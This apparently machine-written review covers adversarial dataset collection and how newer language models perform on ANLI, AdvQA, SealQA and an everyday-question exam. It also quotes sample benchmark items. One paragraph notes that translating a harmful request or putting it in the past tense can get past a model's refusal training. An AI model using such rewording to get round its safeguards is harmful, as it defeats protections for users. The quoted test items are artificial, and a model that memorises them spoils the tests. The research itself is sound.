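| Training data | Rounds | Examples per training passage | Result on ordinary or outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against BiDAF | 1 | About 4 | Small loss on SQuAD, small gain on Natural Questions |
| Kaushik and colleagues, questions that fooled BERT | 1 | About 3 | Worse than normal data on most outside datasets |
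| ANLI | 3 | About 15 | SNLI and MultiNLI nearly unchanged |
| Wallace and colleagues, updated model | 20 | About 690 | Better on the same ten paragraphs, no gain on HANS or MultiNLI |

The choice of test also matters. The 20-round study tested models on new expert-written hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs used in training, so a model could do better by learning more about what those paragraphs imply, without getting better at inference in general. The outside datasets used by Kaushik and colleagues were a harder test of generalisation because they contained mostly new passages and different styles of question.

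Wallace and colleagues chose so few paragraphs to simulate, on a small scale, what many years of collection might achieve across many more. Whether the result would hold at a larger scale is unknown. Writing 700 hypotheses for each of ANLI's 10,776 passages would produce about 7.5 million examples. At ANLI's cost of about a dollar per example, this would cost about $7.5 million, and perhaps more as the model became harder to fool.

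Theory also gives reasons to doubt that more rounds will always help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied an idealised version of the process. In each round, developers train a model that errs on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the current data, annotators find all of its errors on the underlying task, and the next dataset mixes these errors with the earlier data.

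Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5%, and the first model is wrong on 5% of all inputs. Half of the second model's training data consists of those errors. If the second model is wrong on 5% of that data, it can repeat at most 10% of the first model's errors, or 0.5% of all inputs. A third model trained in the same way will also share few errors with the first two. A majority vote among the three fails only when at least two are wrong, so its error rate is on the order of $\epsilon^2$ if the starting data resemble the underlying task closely enough.

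Shirali and colleagues proved that further rounds need not improve on this, because of a form of forgetting. If the data eventually consist of 20 equal parts, a model can get one entire part wrong and still be 95% accurate on the mixture. Wrong labels are also a problem because the process concentrates on them, as happens when researchers select test items that a model gets wrong.

This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues found. But it shows that retraining against the latest failures cannot alone guarantee progress. Running several such processes and combining their models has a better guarantee, with error on the order of $\epsilon^3$, but would be much harder to organise.

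### The debate over mixing and coverage

In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues accept that relying only on adversarial data risks producing unnatural datasets, and they recommend training and testing on both adversarial and ordinary data. They consider a model in the loop clearly useful for evaluation but less clearly useful for producing training data. They suggest that part of the benefit may come from giving writers a partner and a better incentive to work carefully. This fits the evidence that attempts that fail to fool the model can still be good training data.

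They also recommend using the best available models, preferably with different strengths, because the resulting data should remain useful for later models. The *Beat the AI* results support this only when the training data also includes plenty of ordinary data. Without that ordinary data, questions written against the weakest model transferred best to SQuAD and Natural Questions.

Bowman and Dahl are more sceptical. They write mainly about test sets and argue that adversarial collection "does not meaningfully address the causes" of poor benchmarks. Their concern about missing skills also applies to training data, since few of the questions that fooled BERT were "when" questions. In the 20-round study, however, the data became more varied when the model was regularly updated, so adversarially collected data need not lack variety.

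Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit instead of a blank page. Both sides could accept this, and it should keep the questions closer to ordinary ones. Editing worked well in Dynabench's sentiment project, but that result concerned the text people wrote, not how well models trained on it performed.

All of these training comparisons used models that are small and old by 2026 standards. Researchers fine-tuned them on one task, so a few thousand unusual examples could noticeably change what they learned. The same number of examples would be a tiny part of the data used to train a current language model, and their effect could be quite different. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* has people write questions with such models in the loop, but it leaves training on updated sets of these questions to future work.

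Researchers studying attacks on large language models have met a similar coverage problem. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that small, fixed training sets represent the variety of language poorly, so models trained to resist harmful requests can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. The paper proposes using another model to generate a broader range of training prompts.

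## Whether newer models' gains show robustness

Large language models now score far higher on old adversarial datasets than the models that writers originally fooled, usually without being trained specifically on those datasets. They may be better at the task. They may also have seen the test items, or similar text, during training (contamination). Or they may have lost the weaknesses that writers exploited in 2019 and gained others that the old items don't test. Most of the evidence points to broader ability, but recent models still make many errors on tests that researchers built against them.

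### Larger models on Adversarial NLI

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on the development set of ANLI's third round. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from Mistral. All six were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. Each prompt contained at most a few solved examples, then the new item with its possible labels as lettered options. The letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

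The models did poorly with no solved examples. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten, but even then no model exceeded 70%. The improvement over RoBERTa is still large, since RoBERTa scored 22.1% on the round 3 test set without training on ANLI and 44.4% with it. But ANLI remained the hardest of the five inference datasets in the study, and the best models reached 80 to 90% on some of the others.

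Some of the improvement over RoBERTa is a selection effect, because the round 3 examples were written to fool RoBERTa. Comparing the three Llama models largely avoids this problem. The 405-billion-parameter model did best and the smallest did worst, although all three had trained on the same amount of text. Greater ability therefore accounts for at least part of the gain.

Faulty labels are unlikely to explain most of the missing 30 points on ANLI, since the linguist who reviewed its development items questioned only about 5 to 6% of them. Scores on MultiNLI may be closer to their ceiling, since Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on that dataset and found some room for interpretation in every one.

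To test for contamination, they needed models whose training text they could search, so they trained two Llama-style models themselves on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belonged to a run of eight also found in the training text. Items above a chosen threshold counted as contaminated, and the rest as clean. They then calculated

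$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{all items}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{clean items}).$$

If a model has memorised the contaminated items, this figure should be well above zero. Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain and concluded that contamination does not explain high scores on inference datasets.

The evidence is weaker for ANLI than for the others. If an item has 80 tokens in a Wikipedia passage and 20 in the hypothesis, its contamination score could be 80% for a model that was trained on the Wikipedia article but never on ANLI. Almost every ANLI item overlaps with the training text in this way, which leaves very few clean items for comparison. The estimated gain jumped at the strictest threshold, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to the tiny size of the clean group. Their method also misses paraphrases and translations, and it covers only the two models they trained, not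 the six whose scores they report. The low scores are some reassurance, because a model that had memorised ANLI's labels should get more than 70% right.

These results don't set an upper limit on what models in 2026 can achieve. Madaan and colleagues left instruction-tuned models to future work, and they found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported a natural language inference benchmark. How far reasoning models have closed the gap on ANLI is an open question.

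Researchers still use ANLI to compare methods. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the text of each item with a graph of simple facts. This lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI's photo captions but by 9 to 14 points on ANLI's adversarial items. Adding 600,000 ordinary training pairs raised the ANLI score by only 0.6 points.

### A measure that compares models with people

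A model's score alone does not show whether a dataset is still adversarial, because the remaining errors may be on questions that people also get wrong. AdvScore, the measure that Sung and colleagues proposed, addresses this by estimating the skill of people and models on one scale. It uses a model from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\gamma(\beta - \theta)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

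Here $\beta$ is the skill of the person or model and $\theta$ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. $\gamma$ is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the American state or the country. Even a well-informed person has to guess which is meant, so $\gamma$ is close to zero. A clear but difficult question might have the same percentage of correct answers but a much higher $\gamma$.

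AdvScore starts with the margin between skilled people and skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ are the mean skills of the people and models who meet that standard:

$$\mu = \sigma(\gamma(\beta_H - \theta)) - \sigma(\gamma(\beta_M - \theta)).$$

The full score for a question adds a discount and a bonus:

$$\mathrm{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa).$$

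The discount, $\delta$, measures disagreement among experts, defined as people at least one standard deviation above the mean skill. It is the average distance between their predicted chances of success and the group's mean. The bonus, $\kappa$, is larger for questions that better separate strong from weak answerers. Sung and colleagues define it as $1 - e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the integral of $\gamma^2 p(1-p)$ over all levels of skill. When $\gamma$ is positive, $p$ rises from 0 to 1 at a rate of $\gamma p(1-p)$, so the integral equals $\gamma$ and $\kappa = 1 - e^{-\gamma}$.

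One question in AdvQA, the dataset that Sung and colleagues collected, asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. The answer is Vladimir Putin, but GPT-4 stopped one step early and answered "Russia". The published margin for this question is 0.19. The other values below are illustrative, chosen to give that margin and to match the averages for AdvQA.

1. Let $\gamma$ be 2.66. A skilled person is 0.3 above the question's difficulty and has a $\sigma(0.798) = 69\%$ chance of success. A skilled model is exactly at the question's difficulty and has a 50% chance. The margin is 0.19.
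2. Half of the experts have a 76% chance and half have a 92% chance. Their mean is 84%, and each is 8 points away from it, so $\delta = 0.08$.
3. The bonus is $\kappa = 1 - e^{-2.66} = 0.93$.
4. The score is $0.19 / 1.08 \times 1.93 \approx 0.34$.

The bonus nearly doubles the score, while the discount lowers it by only 7%. The discount cannot exceed a third, because $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.5. It also barely penalizes the kind of ambiguity in the Georgia question. When $\gamma$ is near zero, every expert has a predicted chance of about 50%, so $\delta$ is near zero too. Such a question still gets a low score, but only because the margin is also near zero.

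A dataset's AdvScore is the average of its questions' scores. Sung and colleagues compared AdvQA with three older sets, using answers from people and from ten language models. One of the older sets, FM2, contains claims to fact-check that players of a game wrote to fool each other. Another, Bamboogle, contains general-knowledge questions that require combining two facts.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin $\mu$ | Discount $\delta$ | Bonus $\kappa$ |
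|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

A negative score means skilled models do better than skilled people. The bonus makes a negative margin more negative, which is partly why Bamboogle ranks so far below FM2.

The human score that models are compared with depends on who answered. Bamboogle's human answers came from 165 crowd workers, whereas AdvQA's came from crowd workers and eight teams of trivia experts. One Bamboogle respondent, when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, wrote "No idea". A model that knows the director knows more than that respondent, but this is little evidence of whether it can combine facts reliably.

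### How quickly the datasets aged

Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024 as newer models joined the comparison. *Trick Me If You Can* was the most adversarial of the four in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least, although its writers worked in spring 2023 against systems that were already modest for that year, such as DistilBERT and T5.

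The early part of this trend is uncertain because it rests on one model per year from 2020 to 2022, starting with a search-based system called DPR. *Trick Me If You Can* had also been public since 2018, so its questions, or discussions of them, could have entered training data over several more years than those of the other datasets. Sung and colleagues accept that FM2's decline could reflect either better fact-checking or similar questions in training. AdvScore can show that a dataset is no longer harder for models than for people, but not why.

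The questions that stayed difficult give some indication of what 2024 models still lacked. Across AdvQA, questions that relied on common-sense knowledge or were about everyday life tended to have higher scores. One question begins "Take away four from a group including Barnard and Smith" and asks which play is left. Barnard and Smith belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges. Taking four from seven leaves three, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Each fact is easy to find, but the question doesn't name the group or hint at Chekhov.

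Adversarial datasets also become outdated as the world changes. The answer to the BRICS question will be wrong once Russia has another president, just as the ages of the two *Toolbox Murders* films made an ANLI label wrong. Correcting such errors takes continuing work, which few static datasets get.

### Questions that mislead a search engine

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for models that can search the web. Six researchers spent eight months writing factual questions for which a search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. About a quarter of the answers typically change within a year, so the researchers recorded when each answer last changed and when to check it next.

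The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. Pham and colleagues tried each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, smaller versions of both and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web access. They kept only the questions that every model failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. A larger set, Seal-Hard, adds 143 difficult questions that did not pass this filter. The table gives accuracy for OpenAI models using ChatGPT's own search. The last column, calculated from the other two, covers only the 143 added questions.

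| Model | Seal-0 | Seal-Hard | Added questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 15.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 20.5% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 4.5% | 19.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 14.4% | 32.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 60.2% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 63.8% | 80% |

Seal-0 contains only questions that the filtering models, including GPT-4.1, never answered correctly. Those models score zero by construction, so any other model is likely to look like progress. On that set, o4-mini beats GPT-4.1, but it does worse on the added questions. These have the opposite bias, because at least one filtering model answered each of them correctly at least once. That should favour GPT-4.1, yet o3 beats it by about ten points and GPT-5 by over forty. Newer models therefore seem to be much better at this task, rather than just making different mistakes.

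GPT-5's results are less reliable than o3's because Pham and colleagues tested it after they published the dataset. They warn of possible contamination and say they could not stop a model with web access from finding the questions online. GPT-5 scored 15.3% on Seal-0 without search and 43.2% with it. The difference could come from searching well, from finding the published answers, or from both. Memorisation is a less likely explanation because GPT-5's listed knowledge cutoff is September 2024, months before the dataset appeared.

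People also find these questions hard. Five graduate-level researchers each answered 50 Seal-Hard questions, with free use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%, compared with 28.0% for o3. When given five web pages, one of which contained the answer, they averaged 50.4%. GPT-5's 63.8% on the full set is about level with the best person's score on the sample. Although the questions have documented correct answers, a model's failure on one is weak evidence of a flaw that people don't share.

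Web search also makes models vulnerable to distracting text again. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 22.4% on Seal-Hard without search results and 11.0% with them in its prompt. On questions whose answers never change, its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. The effect resembles that of AddSent, except that the distracting text comes from real web pages instead of one added sentence.

Another part of SealQA hides one useful document among up to 30 misleading ones. Earlier language models often missed information in the middle of a long input, but the newer ones showed no clear pattern of this kind. More distractors still lowered their accuracy, though by very different amounts in models of similar age. With the useful document placed first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

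More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on Seal-0. At low, medium and high effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that reasoning longer over misleading pages can mislead a model further. But o4-mini's scores correspond to seven, six and five correct answers out of 111, and these differences are too small to establish a decline.

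### Easy questions, repeated and varied

Google DeepMind took almost the opposite approach in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects questions that most people find easy and tests whether models answer them correctly every time. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

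They started from failures that people had shared on social media and divided these into single skills, such as counting objects or following a strict format. For each skill, they wrote new questions, called seeds. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure on it had to look absurd for such a capable model. Five models from the first half of 2026 also tried each seed four times, and at least one of the 20 attempts had to be wrong.

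This is a much weaker filter than the one for Seal-0. If every attempt at a seed had a 2% chance of error, the seed would still qualify

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of the time. With a 5% chance of error, it would qualify 64% of the time. A typical question in the exam is thus one that models usually get right, and the scores are far from the zeros that strict filtering produces.

Each seed then became a family of four. The three variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The final exam has 136 families, or 544 questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the families include images and that 432 of the questions are private, which should limit contamination.

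The design combines the two kinds of adversarial test. People write the seed questions and keep those that a model gets wrong, as in a human-adversarial dataset. The variants make controlled changes to an existing question, as in a perturbation test, although changing the objects or layout can also change the correct answer. A failure on the seed alone could be due to something odd about one picture. If a model also fails on the variants, it more likely lacks the skill being tested.

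The exam uses several measures, whose names differ by a single symbol:

- Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt.
- Pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.
- Pass⁴ counts it only if all four attempts are correct.
- Family pass⁴ requires all 16 answers in a family to be correct, four for each of its four questions.
- Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once.

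Faisal reports that each model answered every question six times. The usual way to estimate the four-attempt measures from six answers is to consider all 15 ways of picking four. If one of the six answers is wrong, five of the 15 picks contain no error, so pass⁴ falls from 100% to 33%. Pass@1 falls to 83%, and pass@4 stays at 100%.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five scored 96 to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter family pass⁴. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the strict measure, 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest score of the top five, 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

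Part of this drop is arithmetic, since requiring 16 correct answers will lower any score short of 100%. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors fell at random, it would complete only $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$ of the families without a mistake. It completed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Astra also solved every family at least once, so on a few kinds of question the best model can answer correctly but doesn't do so consistently.

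A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and fail when asked the identical question again. Neither a pixel attack nor ANLI measures this kind of reliability. The classifiers in those tests normally gave the same answer to the same input.

The five models used to choose the seeds were two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' mistakes, the seeds may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The weak filter should keep this effect small, but it could change the ranking when scores are close.

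The human comparison is also less one-sided than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four people answered each final seed correctly, with an average of 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored 96 to 98%, although their figure also covers the variants. People who are right 90.8% of the time would probably not often get all 16 answers in a family right either. But the exam measures whether a model is reliable enough to work without supervision, and matching a distracted person may not be good enough for that.

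### Fewer failures of a familiar kind

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all errors) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the error rate on those questions was at least about twice the rate on text-only ones. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This may be because a model that has misread a picture continues to reason from the wrong description.

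These are much the same weaknesses that writers found in visual models in 2021. Counting and reading were among the most common subjects in AdVQA, and models failed on small or partly hidden objects in AVQA. Such errors are now less frequent. Writers fooled the AdVQA model with more than a third of their questions, whereas the best models of 2026 fail on 2 to 4% of attempts at questions chosen because a recent model had answered them wrongly. The two figures come from different kinds of question, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

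This is evidence against the idea that each generation merely swaps old weaknesses for new ones, but it doesn't rule it out. Kelly and colleagues took their categories from failures that were already known, so they would miss a weakness nobody had thought to look for. New settings also create new opportunities for error, as web search did for DeepSeek-R1.

Humanity's First Exam will probably become outdated quickly. Its best scores on single attempts leave little room for improvement, and scores have risen quickly even on much harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first scores were mostly below 10%, but systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* puts the best result of mid-2026 at about 53%. Google has therefore opened a competition, which runs until 15 December 2026, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape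 later versions of the exam.
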